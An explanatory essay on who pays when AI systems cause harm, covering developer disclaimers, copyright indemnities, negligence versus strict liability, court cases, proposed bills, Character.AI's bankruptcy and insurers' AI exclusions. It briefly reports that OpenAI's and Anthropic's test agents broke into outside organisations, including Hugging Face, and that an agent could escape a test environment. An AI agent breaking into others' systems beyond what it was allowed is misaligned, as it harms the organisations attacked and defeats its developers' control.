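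American courts also generally enforce arbitration clauses and bans on class actions. OpenAI's users can still go to a small claims court, but few people will pursue $240 alone, and they cannot combine their claims in a class action. State attorneys general never agreed to these terms, so the arbitration clause should not stop the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026. OpenAI may point out that it tells users not to treat its answers as a sole source of truth, but under consumer protection law, a warning in the small print often does not cure a misleading advertisement.

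### The copyright exception

Developers have chosen to take on one large liability, intellectual property claims against their customers over AI-generated content. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that by the end of 2023 Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had all offered customers protection against these claims. The protection generally did not cover users of free versions.

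Google Cloud and Anthropic both promise to cover customers against claims that a model's output copies someone else's work and claims over how the developer trained the model. Suppose a travel company publishes an article that a model wrote, and a newspaper sues, claiming that the article copies one it published. The travel company tells the developer promptly and lets it run the defence. The developer chooses and pays the lawyers, then pays any judgment, or any settlement it has approved.

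Indemnities for generated content depend on which product the customer uses. Google's applies only to paid use, according to contract wording reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, and Google Cloud publishes a list of the services and models it covers. OpenAI indemnifies customers who build on its models or use its Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare plans, but does not extend the indemnity to ChatGPT Business in the same terms. OpenAI also excludes test versions of its services.

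OpenAI will not pay if:

- the customer knew, or should have known, that the content was likely to infringe someone's rights;
- the customer switched off or ignored filters, citations or other safety features;
- the customer altered the content or combined it with other companies' products;
- the customer had no right to use the material it gave the model;
- the claim concerns a trademark that the customer used in trade;
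- the content came from a third party's service.

The exclusion for altered content could matter a lot, because most businesses edit what a model writes. Read literally, OpenAI's wording removes the protection even if the copied paragraph was in the model's original text and the customer changed only the headline. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that it arises from the customer's changes, so the travel company would still be covered for the copied paragraph. But Anthropic also excludes claims that a customer infringed a patent by using an invention described in the model's answer.

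Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caps this protection. If the newspaper won $5 million, the developer would owe the customer all of it, even if the customer had paid only $200,000 in fees. The pharmacy chain, with the same loss and the same fees, would normally recover no more than $200,000.

Copyright was easier to cover because developers choose the training data and build the filters that stop models from reproducing it, so they understand the risk better than their customers do. They were also already defending lawsuits over the same data, and promising to cover copyright claims helped them sell to companies whose lawyers worried about copying.

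The cost of infringing one work is also easier to estimate than the cost of an injury. American law sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over pirated copies. The total was so large because it covered Anthropic's own copying of hundreds of thousands of books, whereas a customer that publishes one article may have copied only one work.

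The harm from a wrong answer about a drug depends on who reads it, what else they take and whether a pharmacist checks it. One fault could also injure thousands of people in a week. Copyright claims can arrive together too, because a ruling against one set of training data could expose every customer of the models trained on it to similar claims. Developers agreed to cover copyright claims despite that risk, so the risk of many claims at once does not fully explain why they refuse to cover other errors.

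### Whether the disclaimers are fair

Developers have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. They may charge a pharmacy and a games studio the same price for the same amount of text, although a mistake could cost the pharmacy far more. They often do not know what a deployer has built, and they cannot make it hire a pharmacist to check the answers. If they covered every loss, they would have to raise prices, even for customers whose uses are harmless.

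How much developers would have to raise their fees depends on how often their models cause serious losses. If a customer like the pharmacy chain has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $5 million loss, full cover costs the developer an average of $5,000 a year, or 2.5% of the fees. If the chance is 1 in 50, the cost is $100,000, or half the fees. A developer with little experience of such claims may not know which probability is closer to the truth.

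But deployers have limited control. The pharmacy can add human checks but cannot inspect or repair the model. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI can update a service during the contract and must notify the customer only if the update materially reduces what the service can do. If an update causes the error, the developer had the best chance of catching it before release. Capping liability at the fees gives the developer less reason to look for such errors, because it would owe that customer at most $200,000 however serious the error is.

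The developer also knows about the uses it advertises. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, but it tells clinicians always to verify the product's information and states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A developer that markets its model to hospitals cannot easily argue that it never expected medical use.

A developer could also cover part of a customer's loss, rather than all or almost none of it. If it raised the cap to five times the annual fees, the pharmacy chain could recover $1 million of its $5 million loss. That would cost the developer an average of $1,000 a year at the lower risk and $20,000 at the higher one, or 0.5% to 10% of the fees.

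The copyright indemnities require customers to leave the filters on and respect other people's rights. Similar conditions could keep such a promise affordable for drug errors. For example, the developer could cover them only if the pharmacy used approved settings and sent high-risk questions to a pharmacist. The injured woman would benefit only indirectly, because the pharmacy would have more money to pay her.

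## Accepting liability to people who are harmed

A developer could promise to pay the injured woman directly, regardless of its contract with the pharmacy. It could also make her claim easier to win in one of the ways below.

| Form of acceptance | What the developer does | What she would still have to show | Developers that have done it for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public undertaking | Promises to pay for defined harms | That the model caused her injury and the promise covers it | None known |
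| Waiver of defences | Gives up particular arguments in advance, such as that the user broke the terms of use | Everything else the law requires | None known; OpenAI has used that argument in court |
| No-fault claims scheme | Pays set amounts from a fund, under published rules | That her case meets the rules | None known |
| Support for a strict liability law | Lobbies for a law that would bind its rivals too | Her injury and its cause | None known; OpenAI backed a bill to limit liability |

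The developers' copyright indemnities are the nearest equivalent, but they protect paying customers.

A court might refuse to enforce the developer's promise as a contract, because the woman gave nothing in return for it and may never have heard of it. The developer could avoid this by putting the promise in its contract with the pharmacy and naming injured users as intended beneficiaries, since American courts generally let such people sue.

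A claims scheme could follow the American programme for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a small tax on each dose. People with a recognised injury do not have to show that the vaccine was defective or that its maker was careless. They usually have to apply to the programme before they can sue the maker.

### What carmakers promised

In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo was not selling any cars with such a mode at the time, so the promise had no immediate cost.

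Mercedes-Benz went further in practice with Drive Pilot, which it began selling in Germany in 2022. The system drives the car and lets the driver look away from the road, but the driver must take over when asked. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility if a fault in the system caused a crash, though a driver who ignored a request to take over could still be to blame. German law already makes a car's keeper liable regardless of fault and requires insurance, so the statement mattered more to drivers and their insurers than to crash victims, who would have received compensation anyway.

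At launch, Drive Pilot worked only in heavy traffic on approved stretches of motorway, at up to 60 km/h, in daylight and reasonable weather. Mercedes could stop it from switching on in any other conditions. The company could therefore list the likely kinds of crash, estimate how often they would happen and what they would cost, and check the car's records to see whether the person or the system was driving.

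The developer of a general-purpose model can do little of this, because users can ask about anything and the harm may happen days later, when someone acts on an answer. But a developer could accept liability for a narrower service. For example, it could cover answers about interactions between 500 listed drugs, given in English through its own health product, and keep the logs.

It would be even easier for developers to accept liability for harm from their own tests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had chosen the task, run the model and kept the records. No deployer or customer shared control, so OpenAI could promise to pay for harm from such break-ins without becoming liable for anyone else's conduct.

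### How liability affects care and activity

In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell explained how negligence and strict liability affect people who create risks. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has a reason to be careful but not to consider doing less of the risky activity. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too, so it has to consider both how careful to be and how much of the activity to do. But people who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid the risk themselves.

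Suppose a developer's agents have a 3% chance each year of causing $400 million of harm, an expected loss of $12 million. A $5 million precaution would cut the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $4 million. The precaution costs less than the $8 million reduction in expected loss, so the developer ought to take it.

Under strict liability, a developer that always paid for the harm it caused would take a $5 million precaution that cut its expected damages by $8 million. But some victims never learn what harmed them, and others cannot prove it. If the developer pays in only a quarter of cases, the precaution saves it just $2 million, so going without is cheaper. The precaution is worth its cost only if the developer expects to pay in at least 62.5% of cases. Courts could restore the incentive by quadrupling damages from $400 million to $1.6 billion in the cases that succeed, as long as the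 developer had that much money.

Negligence can give a stronger incentive in this example. If courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it avoids the whole $12 million, so the precaution is worthwhile if the developer would otherwise expect to pay in at least about 42% of cases. However, victims also have to prove carelessness, which makes them less likely to win. If they won in a quarter of cases, the precaution would save the developer $3 million, which is still less than it costs.

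Now suppose the developer publicly promises to pay, and this raises the share of cases in which it pays to three-quarters. The precaution would save the developer $6 million, which is more than the $5 million it costs, so the developer takes it. But the developer's yearly cost rises from $3 million (a quarter of $12 million) to $8 million ($5 million for the precaution and three-quarters of $4 million). Society gains $3 million a year overall, while the developer loses $5 million. The developer therefore has a financial reason not to make the promise, unless customers pay more for a service backed by one.

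Negligence also requires a court to decide what counted as reasonable care. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, courts consider precedent and expert opinion, and generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A developer's voluntary standards could therefore help define the care courts expect of its rivals. But frontier models have few detailed standards, so a judge may struggle to decide whether a $5 million precaution was reasonable. Under strict liability, the developer makes that judgement itself and pays for the harm if it is wrong.

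American courts developed strict product liability partly because buyers could no longer judge how goods were made. Another article in Lawfare quotes the judge Roger Traynor, who said that manufacturing processes were often valuable secrets. The methods developers use to train models are often valuable secrets too. A third Lawfare article favors negligence, because it makes courts examine the people who build and manage AI, while strict liability lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm. This is an advantage if a case reaches trial, but many injured people would rather be paid than have a court examine the developer's conduct.

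### What OpenAI has argued in court

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists the company's defences. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help. OpenAI also relied on comparative fault, which reduces damages when the injured person was partly to blame, and on Section 230, the American law that protects internet services from liability for what others post.

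OpenAI also argued misuse, attributing the harm partly to Adam's "unauthorised" and "unforeseeable" use of ChatGPT, according to PC Gamer. OpenAI's terms prohibit questions about self-harm and require parental consent for users under 18. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

A developer could waive some of these defences and keep others. It has a fair reason to dispute causation, since many things can contribute to a suicide, but less reason to argue that a child in distress broke a contract, particularly if it knew that such children used the product. The developer would give up little in most cases by promising never to use the contract argument against minors, and families would have one less defence to contest.

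VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect chatbot makers to have difficulty relying on Section 230 because it covers what users post, not what a company's own product creates.

### The Munich ruling

Google made a similar argument in Germany and lost. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted two publishing companies an interim injunction over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), a search for one publisher's name and the German word for a scam produced a summary that began with "Yes" and linked the publishers to fraud. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The summary mixed in facts about unrelated companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publishers.

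The court rejected three of Google's arguments:

- **Google only displays other people's information.** The summary made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms, so the court treated the claims as Google's own.
- **Users can check the links.** A company remains responsible for a statement even if readers could find out that it is false. The court added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every one.
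- **Liability would make AI search impossible.** Google said this at the hearing but gave no evidence for it. People can also search the web without AI summaries.

The ruling is narrower than some commentators have suggested. The court ordered Google not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awarded no damages. German law allows such an order without proof of fault. The court also left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains, because these publishers had already complained.

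Google said it would appeal the ruling and told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). According to The Decoder, judges in Berlin ruled the other way in early June in a case with a different setting, treating the summaries like ordinary search results, for which Google has only limited liability.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a trend, since courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reasoned similarly. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. The Munich case settles less than that for developers, because Google both built the system and showed its answers to the public. The court did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a company like the pharmacy chain.

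The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomes the ruling. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he argues that a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee, because otherwise it could avoid liability by replacing doctors or lawyers with software. He cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot promised. Air Canada was the deployer, so the case would help the injured woman more against the pharmacy than against the developer.

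Schneier also estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes that every search produces a summary, but even if only a tenth did, 1,600 summaries a second would be wrong. Most wrong summaries do no harm, so a developer that accepted liability would have to cover defined injuries rather than every false sentence.

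### Bills to limit or extend liability

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers of frontier models from claims over major disasters. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion, including harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that a model helped to create. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), one condition was that the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a developer that was careless but not reckless could have owed nothing.

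Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Opposing immunity does not commit the company to paying without proof of fault. SB 315, the Illinois law that the governor signed in July, preserves duties under other law.

Congress has considered both limiting and expanding developers' liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to shield developers from some civil suits if they published their models' design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025). The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explains.

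After the break-ins of 2026, Hawley announced a further bill on rogue agents, and he chaired a hearing on them on 30 September. Graham reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that Hawley introduced the bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Companies could also face criminal penalties for hacking.

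Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. Hawley's bill would help victims most if it added to existing claims rather than replacing them. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified, asked Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers. He warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

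OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the hearing. The company said that it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and that it supported federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". It did not mention compensation. OpenAI and five other companies had signed a White House accord the day before. The accord says every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, but no promise in it to pay anyone has been reported.

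The Senate's September draft would impose a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). If the draft's override of state AI laws covered ordinary negligence claims, people with smaller injuries could lose more than they gained. In October, a House Democrat released another draft, meant to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

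### Treating AI like dynamite

American courts might apply strict liability without a new law by treating some AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they treat blasting. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for this approach because advanced AI poses some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

In *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026), the business law professor Deven Desai develops the argument from an 1868 English court decision. The decision held that a person who keeps something likely to cause harm if it escapes must pay for any damage its escape causes, however careful they were. An AI agent that escapes from a test environment fits that description well.

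The main obstacle is that the rule does not apply to activities in common use. Millions of people use chatbots, so the injured woman would probably lose on this argument and have to rely on product liability or negligence instead. An unreleased model that only a developer's staff can run is not in common use. The organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into therefore have a better case than most users, although no court has tested it yet.

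Strict liability might also make developers more willing to speak openly about risk. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to discourage this, because plaintiffs can use what developers say as evidence. If a developer had to pay whether or not it foresaw the harm, its warnings would have less effect on ordinary damages, though they could still affect punitive damages, which depend on what the company knew.

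### Proving that the model caused the harm

None of these laws would remove the need to prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will be the deciding issue in lawsuits over chatbots and violence, and that the results will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

The problem is easier to measure with medical errors. Suppose 1,000 customers take a painkiller with a blood thinner because of a wrong answer, and 30 of them suffer bleeding, when only 10 would have bled otherwise. The error caused 20 of the 30 cases, but nobody can tell which. For any one of the 30, the chance that the error was to blame is two-thirds. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so all 30 might win. If 20 customers would have bled anyway, the chance falls to a third, and all 30 might lose, although the error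 still injured 10 people.

A claims scheme could avoid this by paying each customer two-thirds of the loss in the first case and a third in the second. The developer would then pay for about as much harm as it had caused. The scheme would need logs of who received the wrong answer and reliable figures for how often such bleeding happens anyway. It would work much less well for a suicide, because no such figure applies to one person.

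### Misuse and open-weight models

Developers also object that they should not pay for what other people do. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that legal duties should depend partly on who controls the system and who can foresee the harm. The developer controls training and built-in safeguards, while the deployer controls who uses the product and whether a person checks its output. Similarly, deployers could be liable under the AI LEAD Act if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

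This supports some exceptions to a promise to pay, but not an exception for every breach of the terms of use. A developer can foresee that customers will ask about medicines despite a warning, but it could reasonably refuse to compensate a criminal who spent weeks defeating its safeguards and then injured himself. The criminal's victims, however, broke no terms, and he may have no money to compensate them. A developer could agree to pay them if its safeguards had failed to meet a published standard, and then try to recover the money from him.

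Accepting liability is harder for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they cannot monitor use, withdraw a faulty version from everyone who has a copy, or charge each user to cover claims. The EU AI Act relaxes some duties for open models, which Teichmann attributes to the developer's loss of control. Kahn (2026) writes in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that strict liability could curtail open-source development.

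But the developer does control the decision to release the weights, and knows that it cannot take them back. Negligence seems a better fit than strict liability for everything anyone later does with the model. A court could ask whether the developer ran the tests a careful company would run before an irreversible release, and whether those tests should have found the harm.

### Innovation and rivals

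Roll Call reported that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the September hearing stressed the need to compete with China. Strict liability would discourage some activity, as intended. Suppose the developer in the earlier example makes a profit of $3 million a year after paying for the $5 million precaution but before any damages, and its agents still cause $4 million of expected harm. It would keep running the service under negligence, but if strict liability made it pay for all the harm, it would lose $1 million a year and might close the service.

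If nobody else benefits from the service, closing it is the right result. But if users gain $6 million a year beyond what they pay, the service does $5 million more good than harm, and society loses when it closes. The developer might be able to raise its prices and keep the service open. The objection is strongest for free or open-weight models, because the developer has no price to raise.

Kahn adds that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that had to pay for a pharmacy chain's mistakes might prefer to run the medicines app itself, so that it could control the checks. People using the app might be safer, but the pharmacy chain would have to compete with the company that supplied its model. Developers would have less reason to do this if liability were divided according to how much control each company had.

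Competition is the strongest reason for a developer not to accept liability unless its rivals do too. In the earlier example, the promise cost the developer $5 million a year, so a rival that promised nothing could charge less. A US law would put the same cost on both. It would also cover a foreign developer that sells in the United States, as long as victims could enforce a judgment against it. The law would not bind a Chinese developer that stayed out of the American market.

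A developer that accepts this argument could still publish the terms on which it would pay people who are harmed, and commit to following them once its main rivals do the same or a law requires it. Until then, the commitment would cost it almost nothing. Legislators could use the terms as a draft, and customers could ask other developers why they had not made the same commitment.

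## Whether the developer could pay

A developer that promises compensation owes money to everyone the promise covers, just as it owes its landlord and lenders. If it goes bankrupt, they all compete for whatever is left. Someone with a promise of compensation, or even a court judgment, can therefore collect only as much as the developer is able to pay.

### Why a company with little to lose takes too little care

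Suppose a developer has assets of $2 billion, and its agents have a 2% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. A $40 million precaution would cut the chance to 1%. This would reduce expected harm by $100 million (1% of $10 billion), so the benefit to society would exceed the cost. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $20 million, and it decides not to pay for it.

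Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Strict liability does not solve it, because the developer would need $4 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself. Negligence works slightly better, since a careful developer owes nothing. By taking the precaution, the developer avoids a 2% chance of losing $2 billion. That saves it an average of $40 million, which equals the cost of the precaution. A developer with $1 billion would skip the precaution under either rule. Higher damages would not help, since the developer cannot pay even the original $10 billion.

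Google's parent, Meta and Microsoft each make tens of billions of dollars a year in profit, so they could survive such a judgment. Developers that depend on new investment are more vulnerable, because investors may refuse to provide more money after a catastrophe, however highly they valued the company before it.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide, and other families later sued too. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's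 *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Character.AI named potential legal liabilities as one cause of its bankruptcy filing, but it was already short of money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relying on 404 Media's account of the court papers, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

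In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed in principle to settle five lawsuits, including Garcia's, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that other families have no settlement fund to claim from and that the terms are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the money came from Google.

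Families with open suits are worse off, because a bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts creditors' actions against the company (Chambers, *Insolvency 2025*, 2025). An injured person's prospects then depend on "a different court, applying a different set of priorities" (Drazen, *Liability, Insurance, and the Automatic Stay*, 2026). The stay does not usually protect other defendants, so a family with a case against Google can generally pursue it. According to the ABI, a bankruptcy research organisation, states can also continue suits that protect health and safety, though they generally cannot use this exception to collect money.

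Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the families would normally have a claim on the proceeds but not against the new owner. The company announced the winning bids on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A company called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, of which only $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The two bids total about 5% of the 2023 valuation. The judge is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

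A bankrupt company's assets go first to lenders with collateral and to the costs of the bankruptcy itself. Injured people usually share the remainder with the other unsecured creditors. If $20 million remains and these creditors are owed $100 million, each would receive 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would get $1 million. Even if Character.AI had promised in 2023 to compensate every injured user, the families would still have to share what remained with the other unsecured creditors. They would do better if the company had insurance that covered their claims, because the insurer would still have to pay.

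### Five ways to secure the money

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | An insurer pays claims up to a limit, in return for a premium | Limits and exclusions may leave out the worst harms |
| Reserve | The developer sets money aside | Other creditors can take it in a bankruptcy unless it sits in a suitable trust |
| Bond | A bank or bonding company guarantees a fixed sum, then recovers it from the developer | The guarantor may want collateral that a young company doesn't have |
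| Industry pool | Developers agree in advance to share the cost of one another's disasters | Careful companies pay for careless ones |
| State-backed layer | The government pays above a certain amount, perhaps for a fee | Taxpayers bear the risk, and developers may take more of it |

A developer could combine these by using a reserve for small claims, insurance for larger ones, and a pool or the government for disasters. Even a modest reserve can help. If Character.AI had put 5% of the money it raised in 2023 into a protected trust for injured users, the trust would have held $7.5 million that the company's other creditors generally could not claim.

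But the $2 billion developer has little reason to insure fully. A premium that covered only the expected loss on $10 billion of harm would be $200 million a year. Without insurance, the developer expects to lose only $40 million a year, because the victims bear the rest. Someone else, such as a legislature or a large customer, would have to require full insurance.

If the developer did have to buy full cover, the precaution would become worthwhile, because it would cost $40 million and save $100 million by halving the fair premium. But the insurer would have to be able to check that the developer had taken the precaution. If it charged every developer the same premium, insurance would remove what little incentive the developer had to take it.

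### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they often covered losses it caused. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares the end of this coverage to the change about twenty years ago, when insurers began excluding hacking losses from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

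In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the wording that most American general liability insurers start from, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists them:

- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
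- **CG 40 48** excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

If the pharmacy chain's policy contained CG 40 47, the chain would have to pay its injured customers the $2 million from its own funds. The woman with internal bleeding would then depend on the chain's finances, as well as the developer's, for her compensation. The exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase American courts may read broadly enough to include cases where a pharmacist was also careless. Lyons expects disputes over the scope of such wording.

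The CG 40 48 exclusion could remove insurance cover for claims like Wolf River Electric's. The solar panel installer sued Google for $110 million, blaming false search results for $24 million in lost sales (Riedenstein, 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). Google could pay $110 million from its own funds, but a claim that size might bankrupt a small developer.

Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for three kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and those for professional mistakes. The newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence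 reports that the exclusion applies to any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI. A developer with this exclusion in its policy would not be covered for claims arising from its main business.

Regulators' approvals do not show how many policies contain these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, thinks insurers are preparing to adopt them soon. Many customers may not notice the change. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients have not checked their cover.

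### What the new policies cover

Specialist AI insurance exists, but the market is thin. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Underwriting Brake* (2026) describes a May 2026 study that compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and found that insurers had chosen narrow specialities. Munich Re concentrates on drift, in which a model's performance worsens over time, while Armilla and Lloyd's concentrate on hallucination, in which a model invents facts.

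Some specialists inspect a system before they insure it. When Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's in 2025, it planned to assess how well each customer's model worked, then pay if the model later fell short. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched the same year, audits systems against its own standard and offers up to $50 million of cover. An insurer that pays for missed faults has more reason than a developer to want a strict audit. But larger insurers back these start-ups' policies, so the start-ups may not bear most of the loss. The $50 million limit would also cover only 0.5% of the $10 billion harm.

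Developers rarely disclose how much insurance they have. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle claims. The $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. The article predates the new exclusions, so this may have changed. A developer could make its promise to pay more credible by publishing its policy limits, its main exclusions and the amount it holds in reserve.

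### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers can price the risk of car crashes because crashes are common and mostly unrelated. AI errors may be too rare for insurers to estimate the risk, and they may also be related. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that approves a whole run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, $20 million would be enough in more than 99% of years. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and a single fault would cause all the losses at once, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

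Insurers have almost no history of AI catastrophes to work from. Ten years without a disaster would still be compatible with a yearly chance of up to 26%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The fair yearly premium for covering a $10 billion harm could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $2.6 billion. An insurer would need about 300 independent years of operation without a disaster to show that the yearly chance was below 1%, and by then the models would be very different.

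Developers' expectations are unlikely to reassure an insurer. Kahn cites an Axios report that top AI executives and researchers believe a major incident is inevitable, and that company officials think a cyberattack is the most likely kind.

Everyday errors are easier to price. An insurer could test a service that answers questions about 500 listed drugs, check the results against the service's logs, and raise the premium if the error rate rose. The developer would have to share those logs and tell the insurer about every update to the model.

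The article *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, argues that insurers should use cover to promote good practice instead of excluding AI. They could require audits, offer discounts for effective safeguards and refuse to cover reckless companies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government action to build a stronger insurance market, mainly because Allen thinks insurance would speed up the use of AI.

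There is less evidence that insurers would make developers safer. Interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally warned that AI insurance could repeat the mistakes cyber insurers made over ransomware. She also said that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If so, insurers cannot simply reuse their existing checklists. Her company aims to supply underwriters with better evidence, so she has an interest in finding their current evidence inadequate. Insurers also compete for customers, so one that demands a thorough audit may lose business to one that asks only for a questionnaire.

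### What nuclear power suggests

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The scheme now has three parts:

1. **Private insurance.** The operator of a large power plant must buy $500 million of cover for each site.
2. **An industry pool.** If an accident costs more than that, every operator pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers together come to roughly $16 billion.
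3. **A cap.** The industry's liability stops there. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims, but has not set aside the money.

After a serious accident, operators must also give up several legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Insurers paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and no accident has yet required money from the pool.

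The pool gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. A similar pool might lead AI developers to watch one another more closely, but there are few of them to share the cost. If five developers each bought $500 million of insurance, each would also have to promise about $3.1 billion to match the nuclear total. The $2 billion developer could not pay that much, and the others would have to inspect a rival's secrets to find out how much risk they were sharing.

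*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap limits what the industry pays but not the harm an accident can do. A low cap would also recreate the judgment-proof problem. If Congress capped liability at $2 billion, a developer worth $50 billion would have the same weak incentive to prevent accidents as one worth $2 billion.

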